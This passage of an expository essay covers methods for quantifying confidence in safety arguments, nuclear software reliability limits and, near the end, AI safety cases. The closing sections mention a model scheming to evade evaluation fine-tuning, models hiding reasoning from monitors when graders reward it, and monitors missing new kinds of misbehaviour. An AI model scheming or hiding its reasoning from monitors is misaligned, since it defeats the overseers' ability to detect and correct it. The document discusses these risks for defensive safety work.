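The second figure is a lower bound however the claims depend on each other. The probability that all four are true would be this low only if no two could be false at the same time, and it cannot be higher than 0.90, the confidence in the weakest claim. It is probably somewhat above 0.754, because the same engineers worked on all four claims and a team that got one wrong is more likely to have got another wrong.

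Even 0.754 understates the confidence in the main claim if the controller can avoid overdoses when one of the four claims is false, as it might if a wrong dose limit were too low. But the makers shouldn't take credit for that kind of luck, so the product is a reasonable figure for how far the argument itself supports the main claim.

The calculation is most useful for deciding what to improve. If the makers raised confidence in the memory proof to 1, the product would rise only to about 0.770. If they instead raised confidence in the dose requirement from 0.90 to 0.95, it would rise to about 0.796. Halving the doubt about the requirement would therefore raise the product nearly three times as much as removing all doubt about memory errors. It may also be cheaper, since a pharmacist could check the dose limits against the drugs' labels. The same advice holds for other inputs, as long as the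 doubt about the requirement is much larger than the doubt about memory errors.

### Why Bloomfield and Rushby changed their rules

In December 2025 Bloomfield and Rushby withdrew their recommendation of the product rule and the sum of doubts for general use, because both rules give very low figures for large arguments. With 100 independent claims at a confidence of 0.99 each, the product is 0.37 and the sum-of-doubts bound is zero. Barrett and colleagues had noticed that this penalises thorough developers, whose safety cases contain more claims.

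Both rules also ignore why an argument has several subclaims. Suppose developers are 95% confident from testing that a program has no unreachable code, and 90% confident of this from static analysis. The product is 85.5%, which is lower than either figure, although a second line of evidence should normally increase confidence.

In their new method, Bloomfield and Rushby think of doubt about a claim as a set of concerns, each a scenario in which the claim is false. They ask how much of that set the subclaims eliminate between them, which depends on how the subclaims are related. The table applies each rule to their example of three subclaims with confidences of 0.90, 0.85 and 0.80:

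| Relation between the subclaims | Rule | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Diverse: they remove the same concerns in independent ways | Multiply the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.997 |
| Partitioned: each covers a separate share of the concerns | Average, weighted by share (here 50%, 30% and 20%) | 0.865 |
| Contained: one covers everything that the others cover | Take the highest confidence | 0.90 |
| Cumulative: each builds on the ones before | Multiply, using each confidence given that the earlier subclaims are true (here 0.90, 0.89 and 0.95) | 0.761 |
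| Old product rule | Multiply the confidences | 0.612 |
| Old sum of doubts | Add the doubts and subtract from 1 | 0.55 |

The results range from 0.55 to 0.997, so the choice of rule can matter more than the confidences. A developer who wants a high figure has an incentive to call the subclaims diverse. Reviewers should therefore ask the developer to justify the rule before debating whether a confidence should be 0.85 or 0.90.

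The diversity rule multiplies the doubt in testing (0.05) by the doubt in static analysis (0.10) to get 0.005, for a confidence of 0.995. Bloomfield and Rushby then multiply this by 0.90, their assumed confidence in the sideclaim that the two methods are diverse enough. The result is just under 0.90, which is lower than the 0.95 from testing alone. That is too pessimistic, because the test results are still valid even if the two methods share blind spots. The containment rule gives 0.95, and Bloomfield and Rushby suggest it as a conservative choice for developers who cannot justify independence.

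The partitioned rule suits claims about separate situations. In one of their examples, 60% of the risk comes from one hazard alone, 30% from another alone and 10% from everything else. Confidences of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.80 in how these are handled give a weighted average of 0.905. Averaging would be wrong for the pump's four claims, because the argument needs all of them to be true. The average would be 0.93, which is higher than the 0.90 confidence in the weakest claim.

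Bloomfield and Rushby come close to this mistake. In an argument that some software is correct, they average confidences of 0.97 in the tests, 0.99 in the specification and 0.92 in the test oracle, and get 0.96. They acknowledge that the average ignores how these claims depend on each other. The cumulative rule fits the pump best, so it is still right to multiply the confidences there, ideally using values that account for the dependence.

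### Networks, belief and ignorance

When claims depend on each other in complicated ways, Bloomfield and Rushby recommend a *Bayesian network*, a diagram in which each node is an uncertain quantity and arrows show which quantities influence which. An assessor supplies probabilities for each node, and software calculates how a change in one affects the others.

Bloomfield and Rushby give an example of a Bayesian network that links a specification, the software, the test oracle and the test result. With the probabilities they chose, the software is 98.5% likely to be correct before testing and 99.5% likely after it passes. However, incorrect software would also pass 33% of the time, mostly because the oracle is unreliable. If the developers first confirm that the specification is testable, incorrect software passes only 13% of the time. The probability that software is correct after passing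 rises only slightly, to 99.85%, so an assessor who looked only at that figure would miss most of the improvement. Bloomfield and Rushby admit that they made up the inputs. They value such networks mainly for exploring what would happen if an assumption changed.

An ordinary probability of 0.5 can mean that the evidence is evenly balanced or that there is no evidence. *Dempster-Shafer theory* distinguishes these cases by letting an assessor assign belief to a set of possibilities without dividing it among them. For example, a poor sensor may indicate only that a traffic light is "red or yellow". The *belief* in red is based only on evidence specifically for red, and its *plausibility* is 1 minus the belief that the light is some other colour. The gap between them represents ignorance. Researchers have proposed many rules for combining such beliefs, and these can give very different answers.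 Bloomfield and Rushby consider the theory a poor fit for the logical steps inside a safety argument.

*Subjective logic* is a related approach that describes an opinion with three numbers, for belief, disbelief and uncertainty, which add up to 1. In the usual version, r favourable and s unfavourable observations give

belief = r / (r + s + 2), disbelief = s / (r + s + 2), uncertainty = 2 / (r + s + 2)

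Eight successes and no failures give a belief of 0.8 and an uncertainty of 0.2. With 800 successes and 200 failures, belief is again about 0.8, but nearly all of the remaining 0.2 is disbelief. A developer should collect more data in the first case and fix the system in the second.

Two papers from 2026 apply subjective logic to safety arguments. In one of them, *Towards a compositional semantics for quantitative confidence assessment in assurance arguments*, Herd, Kelly and colleagues (2026) attach an opinion to every claim and piece of evidence, and a calculation to every link between them. The links have their own uncertainty. In a small example with assumed inputs, belief in the main claim reached only 0.86 even when they treated every piece of evidence as certain. With weaker evidence, belief was 0.74, with 0.05 disbelief and 0.21 uncertainty. They acknowledge that their rules often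 assume independence where there is none, as when several performance measures come from the same dataset. Larger arguments also require experts to supply many more opinions.

In *A Subjective Logic-based method for runtime confidence updates in safety arguments*, Herd, Heinemann and colleagues (2026) extend the approach to systems in use. They tested it in a driving simulator on software that detects traffic cones. A monitor checked ten video frames at a time and counted those in which the software missed at least half of the nearby cones. Confidence rose slightly if there were no such frames and fell immediately if there were any.

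This penalty deliberately departs from the usual rules for updating a probability, so the resulting figure is more useful as an alarm than as the chance that a claim is true. The simulator also gave the monitor the position of every cone. On a real road, the monitor would need another way to detect which cones the software had missed.

### NASA's review of twelve methods

The most thorough criticism of such methods is *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, by the NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016). They reviewed 12 techniques from 15 papers. Five used Bayesian networks, six used Dempster-Shafer theory or something related, and one used weighted averages. They tried to reproduce each technique's published example, then changed the example to see whether the result stayed plausible. They found implausible results for nine of the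 12. Two of the other three had no worked example they could reproduce, and the third's example was not suited to such changes.

One of Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples concerns a Dempster-Shafer technique by Ayoub and colleagues, which rates evidence by its sufficiency, insufficiency and uncertainty. The example is a hypothetical system with 21 hazards. Formal proofs show that the developers eliminated the first 20, and each proof has a sufficiency of 0.80, an insufficiency of 0.10 and an uncertainty of 0.10. A fault tree analysis and tests address the last hazard, with a combined sufficiency of 0.815. The technique averages the 21 results with equal weights and gives the safety claim a sufficiency of 0.801.

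They then supposed that someone had entered the premises of the twentieth proof incorrectly, so that it did not show what it was meant to. Its sufficiency dropped to 0.05 and its insufficiency rose to 0.90. But because the other 20 results were good, the sufficiency of the safety claim fell only from 0.801 to 0.765, with an uncertainty of 0.096. Ayoub and colleagues had rejected an argument whose uncertainty was very high relative to its sufficiency. By that test, this argument is still acceptable, although there is no good evidence that the developers eliminated one of the hazards.

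Graydon and Holloway next merged the first 19 hazards into one without changing the system or the evidence. They reported that the sufficiency fell to 0.079, but this appears to be an arithmetic mistake, because it results from dividing by 21 when only three hazards remain. Dividing by three gives 0.555, with an uncertainty of only 0.075, so the argument would still pass. Their objection is weaker with the corrected figure but still holds, because changing how engineers count hazards should not move the sufficiency from 0.765 to 0.555.

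Another counterexample concerns whether a hazard list is complete, the same kind of problem as the pump's missing stuck key. Graydon and Holloway lowered confidence in the list's completeness from 99.9% to 0.1% in a technique based on Bayesian networks. The resulting confidence that the system was safe fell only from 90.0% to 86.4%.

They also looked for evidence that any of the techniques worked and found two studies. In the first, 31 master's students assessed small arguments, and the technique's results differed from the students' own assessments by roughly one step on a verbal scale. But the researchers had tuned the technique using the same students' answers. In the second, 13 of 21 safety experts agreed that a technique would make assessments more accurate, which shows only what they expected.

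Graydon and Holloway concluded that nobody should rely on techniques for quantifying confidence to decide whether a critical system may go into service until there is strong, direct evidence that the results are trustworthy. They suggested testing whether different people who apply a technique to the same argument get similar results, whether different but acceptable arguments for the same system score alike, and whether systems with higher scores have fewer accidents. The last test is hard to carry out because accidents are rare and most safety arguments are confidential.

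### How far the reply goes

Bloomfield and Rushby reply that these counterexamples do not affect their method, because they calculate confidence only after they have judged an argument to be logically sound. An assessor who knew that the twentieth proof was void would reject the claim it supports without calculating confidence. For the hazard list, they multiply confidence in the handling of the listed hazards by confidence that the list is complete. With 90% confidence in the handling, the result is 89.9% if the list is almost certainly complete and 76.5% if confidence in its completeness is 85%.

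This is a good answer to the counterexamples with very weak claims, but it is less convincing when a weak claim is still good enough for an assessor to accept. If 20 of 21 equally weighted claims have a confidence of 0.99 and the other has 0.60, the average is 0.97, which again hides the weak claim. Bloomfield and Rushby point out that putting a number on each claim makes the weak one visible, and they suggest using the old rules as an extra warning. That works for assessors who read the individual figures, but a committee that sees only the average would still miss the weak claim.

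Bloomfield and Rushby also respond to the criticism that splitting a claim can raise the average confidence. Two equally weighted subclaims with confidences of 0.95 and 0.50 average 0.725, but if a developer splits the stronger one into ten, each still at 0.95, the average of the 11 subclaims rises to 0.909. They call this contrived and say that arguments usually have natural divisions. Their own formula gives a better answer, because splitting a subclaim does not change its share of the risk. The ten parts should therefore divide the original weight between them, which keeps the result at 0.725.

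None of this shows that the figures are accurate. Bloomfield and Rushby support their method with worked examples and assumed inputs, the same kind of support that Graydon and Holloway found inadequate in 2016. They do not test whether two teams would reach similar figures for the same case, or whether systems with higher figures turn out to be safer. The method is therefore reasonable for comparing options within one case, such as a better memory proof and a better dose requirement, where the same assessors supply all the inputs. A rule that approves any pump with a confidence above 0.95 would need such evidence, which nobody in this exchange has produced. Bloomfield and Rushby themselves give the numbers a supporting role, after the logical assessment and the search for defeaters.

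### A trial on an AI safety case

Barrett and colleagues tried the earlier version of the method on an argument that an AI model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. They needed probabilities for questions that no test can settle, such as whether a company would take a profitable model offline in an emergency. The standard approach is a *Delphi* panel, in which experts give estimates separately, see a summary of everyone's answers and revise their own. Barrett and colleagues replaced the experts with 50 copies of OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini, each told to play a role such as economist or policy analyst. The panel answered for up to five rounds, stopping early if the estimates were close enough. Copies whose answers had changed least between rounds counted more towards the final figure.

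In the first test, the panel answered 100 yes-or-no questions from the forecasting website Metaculus. The outcomes became known only after the model's training data ended. The panel's probabilities matched how often events happened more closely than the site's human forecasts did. Its forecasts were also less extreme, and it tended to be wrong more often when its members disagreed.

They then asked the panel how likely each of eight defeaters to the cyber argument was to be justified. The panel gave 67% to the defeater that developers have incentives not to shut a model down, and 73% to the defeater that attackers' own datasets undermine the evaluation. The lowest estimate, 19%, was for the defeater that the model schemes to get around the fine-tuning used in its evaluation. The other five were between 62% and 71%. When they repeated the procedure ten times, each estimate typically varied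 by only 4 to 7 percentage points.

Barrett and colleagues present this consistency as an advantage over human experts, whose estimates can vary widely. But 50 copies of one model have the same training and probably miss many of the same problems, whatever roles they play. Graydon and Holloway had pointed out that a technique that always reports medium confidence would be perfectly repeatable but uninformative. Seven of the eight estimates are within 11 points of each other, so the panel gives little help in deciding which doubts matter most. Success at forecasting public events does not establish that a model can judge flaws in a technical argument. Barrett and colleagues call their confidence in the panel preliminary and expect a mixture of people and models to do better. A new panel using current models, which are far ahead of GPT-4o-mini, might distinguish the defeaters better.

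Barrett and colleagues also calculated confidence in a small part of the argument, the claim that the developer would detect a new kind of AI-enabled attack and take the model offline within seven days. This requires detecting the attack within one day, updating the safety case within five, and shutting the model down within one more. With the sideclaims, the calculation has seven inputs. Using illustrative values, they got a confidence of 20% from the product rule and 0% from the sum of doubts. To reach 95%, each input would have to be about 99.3%, which they thought would be extremely difficult. The full safety case has many more claims, and 95% might still be too low for the most serious risks.

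They noted that both rules ignore connections between the claims, such as a shared team and budget for monitoring, revision and shutdown. Arguments with several independent lines of evidence might do better. They left open whether any practical method could provide the very high confidence needed for catastrophic risks. They still recommend assessing confidence in this way, because producing the numbers improves safety cases even when the numbers themselves are not credible.

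Bloomfield and Rushby returned to this example in 2025 to see whether their new rules would give a more precise result. They concluded that the three steps are cumulative, since each depends on the success of the one before, so the product rule is exactly right for them. The three confidences of 0.48, 0.81 and 0.56 still multiply to about 0.22. The developer could raise this figure only by improving the monitoring, the revision process or the shutdown procedure, or by finding better evidence that they work.

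## Should there be a ceiling on what automated evidence can support?

The infusion pump's makers can rerun their tests and their model checker every night, and each pass seems to justify a little more confidence. A ceiling sets a limit in advance on what this evidence can support. It can cap an assessor's confidence in a claim at, for example, 98%, however many passes there are. It can also cap the reliability a developer may claim, for example by ruling out any claimed probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 10,000. The cap on confidence follows from arithmetic even if no rule states it, while the cap on claimed reliability is a policy choice that nuclear regulators have already made.

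### Why repeating a check stops helping

Suppose that, before anyone runs a check, an assessor assigns probability π to the controller being flawless. A flawless controller always passes. Some flawed controllers also always pass because the check cannot detect their kind of flaw. For example, a controller may have the same misplaced decimal point as its test oracle. Let β be the share of flawed controllers that always pass.

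Now assume, generously, that enough repetition exposes every other flaw. A controller that still passes is then either flawless, which had probability π at the start, or flawed in a way the check cannot detect, which had probability (1 − π)β. The assessor's belief that it is flawless therefore cannot rise above

π / (π + (1 − π)β)

With π = 0.9 and β = 0.2, the ceiling is 0.9/0.92, or about 0.978. If each run independently has an even chance of exposing a detectable flaw, the assessor's belief is 0.938 after one pass, 0.976 after five and 0.978 after ten. A million more passes would raise it by less than 0.0001.

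A check with different blind spots raises the ceiling. Suppose a pharmacist who compares the dose limits with the drugs' labels would catch three-quarters of the flawed controllers that always pass the tests. The share of flawed controllers that pass every check then drops from 0.2 to 0.05, and the ceiling rises to about 0.994. A second test suite built from the same faulty document would leave the ceiling at 0.978, and so might a second language model with the same training as the first.

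β is the weak point of the formula, because nobody can count the flaws that a check never finds, and planted flaws give only a rough estimate. β may be close to 1 for mistakes in the requirement itself, since nearly all the faulty harnesses that Kolyakov and colleagues found had passed. If β is 1, the ceiling equals π, and the check adds nothing to what the assessor already believed.

### What a small doubt does to a reliability claim

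The controller's 10,000 passes give a 95% upper bound of 0.0003 on its pfd. A statistical bound does not by itself determine what anyone should believe, but suppose for simplicity that an assessor is therefore 95% sure the pfd is below this bound. She might then want to know how likely the controller is to fail on the next demand.

Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues (2011), in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems*, worked out the worst case. Let y be the claimed limit on the pfd and x the assessor's doubt, so that her belief in the claim is 1 − x. If the claim is true, the worst possible pfd is y itself. If it is false, she has given no information about how bad the system is, so the worst possible pfd is 1. The chance of failure on the next demand is then at most

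(1 − x)y + x = x + y − xy

For the pump, x is 0.05 and y is 0.0003, which gives about 5%, nearly 170 times the claimed limit. Almost all of this comes from the doubt, x. More tests of the same length would lower y, but the result cannot fall below x. An assessor would need to be 99.91% confident that the true pfd is below 1 in 10,000 to treat a pfd of 1 in 1,000 as certain.

Bishop and colleagues agree that this is too pessimistic to be useful on its own. A controller that fails on every demand would not pass a single test, so new failure-free demands quickly rule out the worst possibilities. The pump's makers cannot count their 10,000 demands again, because the 95% belief is already based on them. But with 100 new failure-free demands, the same method would reduce the worst case from 5% to about 5 in 10,000.

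The table gives results that Bishop and colleagues calculated for an expert who starts out 95% confident that the pfd is no higher than 0.0005:

| New failure-free demands | Worst case if the expert rules out perfection | Worst case if the expert gives perfection a 50% chance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.0505 | 0.0502 |
| 10 | 0.0023 | 0.0020 |
| 100 | 0.00069 | 0.00042 |
| 1,000 | 0.00052 | 0.00019 |

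In the middle column, the figure approaches 0.0005 but never goes below it, however many demands succeed. The expert has not said how the 95% belief is spread below that limit, so the calculation puts all of it at the limit. An expert who also thinks the system might have no faults can justify any figure above zero after enough successful demands.

These results depend on the same conditions as the bound from the original tests, including an oracle that never misses a failure. If the assessor's 5% doubt is mainly about the oracle, testing more demands with the same oracle will not reduce that doubt.

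### Systems that may be perfect

Bishop and colleagues think that experts would find it easier to justify some belief that a system's probability of failure on demand is exactly zero than a belief that a complex system has faults and almost never fails. An expert could point to a very simple function, a simple design and some formal verification, and conclude that the developers may have got the system completely right.

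*Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems* (Littlewood and Rushby, 2012) presents a method based on this idea for systems with two channels, either of which can bring the system to a safe state. Channel A is complex, and its developers claim only that it has a low pfd, called *a*. Channel B is so simple that it may be *perfect*, meaning that it will never have a critical failure, however long it runs. The probability that B is not perfect is called *b*.

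The system can fail only when A fails and B is imperfect. Littlewood and Rushby make the harsh assumption that an imperfect B fails every time A does. Even so, the probability of a system failure is no more than

a × b

Multiplying the probabilities of failure on demand of two ordinary channels is usually a mistake, because a demand that is hard for one tends to be hard for the other. Multiplication is legitimate here because B's imperfection does not change from one demand to the next. For someone who knows both a and b, seeing A fail on a hard demand is no evidence that B has a flaw.

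A proof that B meets its specification does not make B perfect, because the specification may be wrong. Littlewood and Rushby therefore define perfection as the absence of critical failures rather than agreement with the specification, and treat a proof as a reason to assign a lower b. They consider values of b between 1 in 100 and 1 in 10,000 credible.

The lower end of that range is very demanding. If an assessor is 90% confident that B is perfect before seeing the proof, then by the blind-spot formula the proof lowers b to 1 in 100 only if no more than about 9% of flawed versions of B would have passed the same check. For b to reach 1 in 10,000, that share must be below 1 in 1,000. Littlewood and Rushby acknowledged that nobody had experience in assessing such probabilities. A later paper, *Conservative claims for the probability of perfection of a software-based system*, proposes using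 the operating records of earlier, similar systems, which would not help with the first product of its kind.

In practice, assessors don't know a and b, and their doubts about the two may be connected. If A fails a test because its developers misunderstood a requirement, B's developers may have misunderstood it too. Littlewood and Rushby allow for this with a separate probability C that some common cause defeats both channels. A slightly conservative figure for the whole system is then

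C + a × b

With 1 in 100,000 for C, 1 in 1,000 for a and 1 in 100 for b, the result is 2 in 100,000. If better evidence brought both a and b down to 1 in 10,000, their product would be 1 in 100 million, but the total would still be just over 1 in 100,000. C, the allowance for common causes, therefore limits how far reducing a and b can lower the total. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues (2017) returned to the problem of connected beliefs, which the product rule does not solve.

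### The limits that nuclear regulators set

Britain's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) has an explicit ceiling. *Computer Based Safety Systems* (2023), ONR's guide for its inspectors, sets the default limit for a system that depends on software at a probability of failure on demand (pfd) of about 3 in 10, so software gets almost no credit by default. ONR uses 3 in 10 instead of 1 in 10 to make clear that a developer who claims about 1 in 10 has to justify it.

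The justification has two legs:

- **Production excellence.** The developers show that they built the system well from the first specification to the finished installation. They follow current standards, run a modern quality management system and test every function. People who did not specify or design the system do the main testing.
- **Independent confidence-building.** A team independent of the suppliers examines the finished software, preferably with different methods. Its static analysis tool, for example, should differ from the one the designers used.

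ONR may ask for less on one leg if the other is stronger, but both have to be sound. If the independent team finds many faults, the developer has to fix them, look for similar errors elsewhere, and then repeat enough of the independent checks, because the faults cast doubt on the whole production process.

The blind-spot formula supports the insistence on different people and different tools. A second team that reran the suppliers' tests would confirm that the suppliers had reported them honestly, but would not change β.

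How low a claim may go depends on the importance of the system, with class 1 the most important:

| Safety class | Pfd that ONR initially accepts | Lowest pfd with further evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 |

ONR considers 1 in 10,000 the best figure that current techniques can justify for a single computer-based safety system. It also tells inspectors to reject any claim that a system detects 100% of its own hardware faults.

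ONR requires 95% to 99% confidence in these figures, so it sets both a ceiling on the pfd and a minimum confidence. Even so, by the formula of Bishop and colleagues, 99% confidence in a pfd of 1 in 10,000 is compatible with a 1% chance of failure on the next demand. They noted that when the Sizewell B nuclear power station was being licensed in the early 1990s, it was unclear how the remaining 1% of doubt was handled, or whether people simply treated the claimed figure as true.

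Developers have adapted to the two legs. In March 2011, a reactor safety report published by EDF Energy (2012) gained a section that uses them to justify software-based systems and includes statistical testing.

The Regulator Task Force on Safety Critical Software's *Licensing of safety critical software for nuclear reactors* (2026) sets out the common position of eleven organisations from nine countries, including ONR. The task force wants regulators to treat claims of a failure probability below 1 in 10,000 for a single system with "extreme caution", but does not forbid them. It considers its positions applicable to artificial intelligence in nuclear plants too.

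### Factories and aircraft

IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems in industry, has four safety integrity levels, the strictest of which extends to a pfd of 1 in 100,000. The level determines which techniques developers have to consider, such as formal methods or defensive programming, in which the software checks for values that should never occur. ONR expects the techniques of the strictest level for its class 1 systems but accepts no claim of a pfd below 1 in 10,000.

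Using the right techniques does not show that they worked. Bishop and colleagues criticised the 2000 edition of IEC 61508 for not addressing how confident anyone could be that a system built to a given level has the corresponding pfd. A developer who cites the level as proof of the pfd makes the kind of unsupported inference that ONR's second leg is meant to catch.

Aviation avoids the problem by not requiring a number. Rapita Systems' *Introduction to DO-178C* explains that engineers can calculate how often a system fails from the failure rates of its mechanical and electronic parts, but have no agreed way to calculate a failure rate for design errors. They rely instead on a development process with specific steps for finding and removing such errors. The NASA researcher Holloway quotes DO-178C's stated purpose as producing software "with a level of confidence in safety that complies with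 airworthiness requirements", but the guidelines don't quantify that confidence.

DO-178C sets no numerical ceiling, but it also doesn't give developers a numerical claim that a ceiling could limit. The numerical target, one in a billion for catastrophic failures, applies at the level of the aircraft. Littlewood and Rushby suggest that the DO-178C process is best seen as evidence that the software may be perfect, and they consider its safety record good support for this view. They also cite a position paper in which certification experts from Europe and the Americas doubted that any amount of careful development could justify enough confidence in the most critical software. The experts recommended fault-tolerant designs, such as adding a second, different implementation, which in effect limits what can be claimed for a single complex system.

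### How a ceiling changes the design

A ceiling has the most effect when a plant needs more reliability than can be credited to one system. At Sizewell B, the equipment that shuts down the reactor in an emergency needed a probability of failure on demand of 1 in 10 million, which was lower than any single computer-based system could be credited with.

The station has a primary protection system with about 100,000 lines of code and a much simpler secondary system that does not depend on software. The primary system originally had to achieve 1 in 10,000, but experts could not agree that the evidence was strong enough. A review of the whole safety case then found that 1 in 1,000 was enough, partly because the simple secondary system could support a stronger claim. Multiplying the primary system's 1 in 1,000 by the secondary system's 1 in 10,000 gives the required 1 in 10 million. Statistical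 tests after the reactor was licensed supported 1 in 1,000 for the primary system.

The multiplication is optimistic by Littlewood and Rushby's standards, because with their allowance of 1 in 100,000 for common causes, no pair of systems could reach 1 in 10 million. They think a much smaller allowance might be plausible for two channels that share almost nothing, but they prefer the larger one because it also covers connections between an assessor's doubts.

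Where a function needs a probability of failure on demand (pfd) below 1 in 10,000, the UK's Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) now expects a simple hardware system as the second line of protection. It will consider two different computer-based systems only as a special case, with an independent assessment of everything that could make both fail together. Despite much research, ONR regards it as an open question whether anyone can show that two complex computer systems are independent enough to multiply their failure probabilities.

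A second system helps most if it works in a different way. The task force recommends *functional diversity*. For example, one system shuts down the reactor when the temperature is too high, and the other does so when the pressure is too high. If two teams write separate programs from the same specification, both programs can inherit a mistake in it.

The second system must also be able to act when the first one is wrong. On 8 February 2005, an Airbus A340 flying from Hong Kong to London lost power in two engines, although there was plenty of fuel in other tanks. Two computers controlled fuel transfer between tanks, and the one judged healthier was in charge. It produced the right commands but could not send them. A separate device monitored the fuel level, but the aircraft's warning computer ignored that device's alarm unless both control computers had failed. The crew landed safely in Amsterdam.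 Littlewood and Rushby, who describe the incident, treat it as essentially a common-cause failure, since the same mistaken idea of what counted as a healthy computer affected both the fuel control and the warning.

The pump's makers could borrow the reasoning behind the nuclear limits, although the limits themselves do not apply to infusion pumps. Suppose their target is a chance of about 1 in 100,000 per demand that the pump exceeds a drug's maximum rate. Their tests support only 3 in 10,000 for the controller. To demonstrate the target by testing alone, they would need 300,000 failure-free demands at 95% confidence.

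Instead, they could add a small circuit that measures the actual flow and stops the motor above the maximum rate. If they can justify a 1 in 100 chance that the circuit is imperfect, the product is 3 in a million, which leaves 7 in a million for common causes. They would have to take the circuit's limits from the drug labels, not from the document the controller was based on, or the misplaced decimal point would make both fail. They would still need stuck-key detection, which no fixed limit can replace.

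Extra protection can also cause harm. A circuit that stops the motor unnecessarily could deprive a patient of a drug they need. An unnecessary reactor shutdown usually costs money, but Littlewood and Rushby point out that such false alarms are dangerous in some systems, so they include false alarms in the overall risk. A regulator who uses a ceiling to force a second system into the design should do the same.

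### Is the number arbitrary?

The figure of 1 in 10,000 is close to the point where direct evidence becomes impractical, though a regulator could just as well have chosen 1 in 5,000 or 1 in 20,000. Supporting 1 in 10,000 with 99% confidence takes about 46,000 failure-free tests, and supporting 1 in 100,000 would take about 460,000. For a reactor, each test has to imitate how temperatures, pressures and other readings change as a fault develops, often using simulation software that itself needs checking. Littlewood and Rushby also put the practical limit of statistical testing at about 1 in 10,000.

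They also give a reason for having a limit. Assessors always have some doubt about whether the safety requirements are right and whether a common cause could defeat every protection. A limit stops developers from arguing this doubt down to almost nothing, one plausible step at a time. The exact figure is a sensible convention, and it is much easier to agree on before the results arrive than when a finished plant is waiting for approval.

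A fixed ceiling on confidence would be harder to defend. The ceiling would depend on β, the share of flaws that a check would always miss. There is no equivalent of a test count for β, and it differs greatly between a proof about memory errors and a test of dose limits. A rule that no automated check may support more than 98% confidence would therefore be too strict for some claims and far too generous for others. It is better to ask developers to estimate β and give their reasons, and to work out the ceiling from that estimate.

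### Does a ceiling remove the reward for better evidence?

A developer whose system has reached a failure probability of 1 in 10,000 gains nothing under ONR's rules from showing that it is ten times better, so two systems of very different quality may end up with the same figure. This is a real drawback, especially for developers of very simple, thoroughly verified systems, which are the systems that could most credibly be perfect.

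Excessive caution can also distort decisions. Operators use *probabilistic safety analysis*, which combines the failure probabilities of many parts, to find where a plant is most at risk. If the analysis overstates how often the software fails, operators may spend money on the software instead of on a valve that is more likely to cause an accident. A research report for ONR recommends guidance on breaking software-based systems down in more detail in these analyses, partly to reduce such conservatism.

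ONR already allows for this to some extent. In particular circumstances, it may accept a best estimate below 1 in 10,000 for the probabilistic analysis, while holding the system itself to the stricter limit. It also recognises that advances in software engineering may one day justify a lower figure. Below the ceiling, better evidence can still support a stronger claim. A class 2 system starts at 1 in 100 and can reach 1 in 1,000 if its developers do more.

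A ceiling also removes little reward if the extra evidence is more of the same. In the example with π = 0.9 and β = 0.2, everything after the tenth pass was worth less than 0.0001. A ceiling pushes the developer to spend money on a different kind of check or a second protection, where it does more good. The objection is stronger if the ceiling stays in place after someone finds a new kind of evidence, so regulators should review the figure when methods change. ONR's guide is due for its next major review in December 2026.

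A study group on the safety of operational computer systems, which advised Britain's nuclear regulators in the 1990s, discussed another way to keep developers working. British law already expects them to make risks as low as reasonably practicable. The group considered a matching duty to be as confident as reasonably practicable, so that a developer who could cheaply remove a doubt would have to do so. According to Bishop and colleagues, nobody had adopted the idea as a formal requirement by 2011. The duty would fit well with a ceiling, because developers would still have a reason to test a claim that had already reached its limit.

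### Could developers treat the ceiling as a target?

Once a regulator publishes 1 in 10,000 as the strongest claim it will accept, developers may start to claim exactly that. The figure then looks like a measurement, although it is only the limit. ONR tries to prevent this by making the limit conditional on the evidence. The claim for Sizewell B's primary system ended up at 1 in 1,000 because the experts were not convinced of the stronger figure. The pump's makers would not be entitled to claim 1 in 10,000 either, because their bound is 3 in 10,000.

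Developers can also get around a ceiling by splitting a claim. Suppose a plant has four minor control systems, each with the default pfd of 3 in 10, which needs no special justification. If their failures were independent, all four would fail together on about 1 demand in 120. The developer could then claim a more than hundredfold reduction in risk without having thoroughly examined any of the software. But if the systems share a software library, one fault could disable all four.

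ONR therefore tells inspectors to limit the combined credit for such systems in any one accident sequence to about 1 in 10. The task force has a similar rule against using four systems, each with a pfd of 1 in 10, in place of one with a pfd of 1 in 10,000. A ceiling on single systems would be of little use without such rules.

Developers can report the evidence and the permitted claim separately so that reviewers don't mistake the limit for a test result. A reviewer who reads "The tests support a pfd of 3 in 10,000 at 95% confidence; the limit for this class is 1 in 10,000" can see that the system has not reached the ceiling. If later tests support 1 in 50,000, reviewers will see from the same wording that the rule limits the claim to 1 in 10,000 even though the tests support a lower pfd.

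## How do AI developers and their reviewers state the limits of safety evidence?

Britain's nuclear regulator tells developers in advance how strong a claim it will accept for software, but the companies that build the most capable AI models face no such limit. They choose what to claim and how to express their confidence, and they mostly judge for themselves whether the evidence is good enough. Two of the leading developers, OpenAI and Anthropic, published a good deal in 2026 about how they do this.

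### What OpenAI asks for before training

OpenAI's guidelines of 28 September 2026, *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, cover reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and a grader rewards its successes. OpenAI thinks developers should have to write structured safety documents before continuing any reinforcement learning run of a frontier model. Ideally these would be safety cases, but the company calls that an "aspirational north star" and concedes that they will be hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power, because new complexity emerges at each level of capability. If a manufacturer changes an infusion pump's controller, much of the old evidence may still apply, but a more capable AI model may have abilities that nobody planned and earlier tests did not cover.

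The guidelines ask for evidence about alignment training (teaching a model to act as its developers intend), containment and monitoring. According to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, developers should have AI agents and people review the training data and should track whether models recognise tests, with thresholds that block a run. They should also keep unalterable records of what agents did, so that investigators can rely on them later.

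A model's step-by-step reasoning is useful evidence only as long as training does not shape it. One of the guidelines is therefore that automated graders should not see this reasoning. A model rewarded for how its reasoning looks may learn to hide what monitors need to see.

OpenAI also wants monitors with high recall, meaning they catch nearly every case of the misbehaviour they look for. Developers can measure recall only on kinds of misbehaviour they already know about. A monitor that catches 99% of cases of known kinds might catch none of a new kind, so a safety case should list the kinds of misbehaviour used to measure recall.

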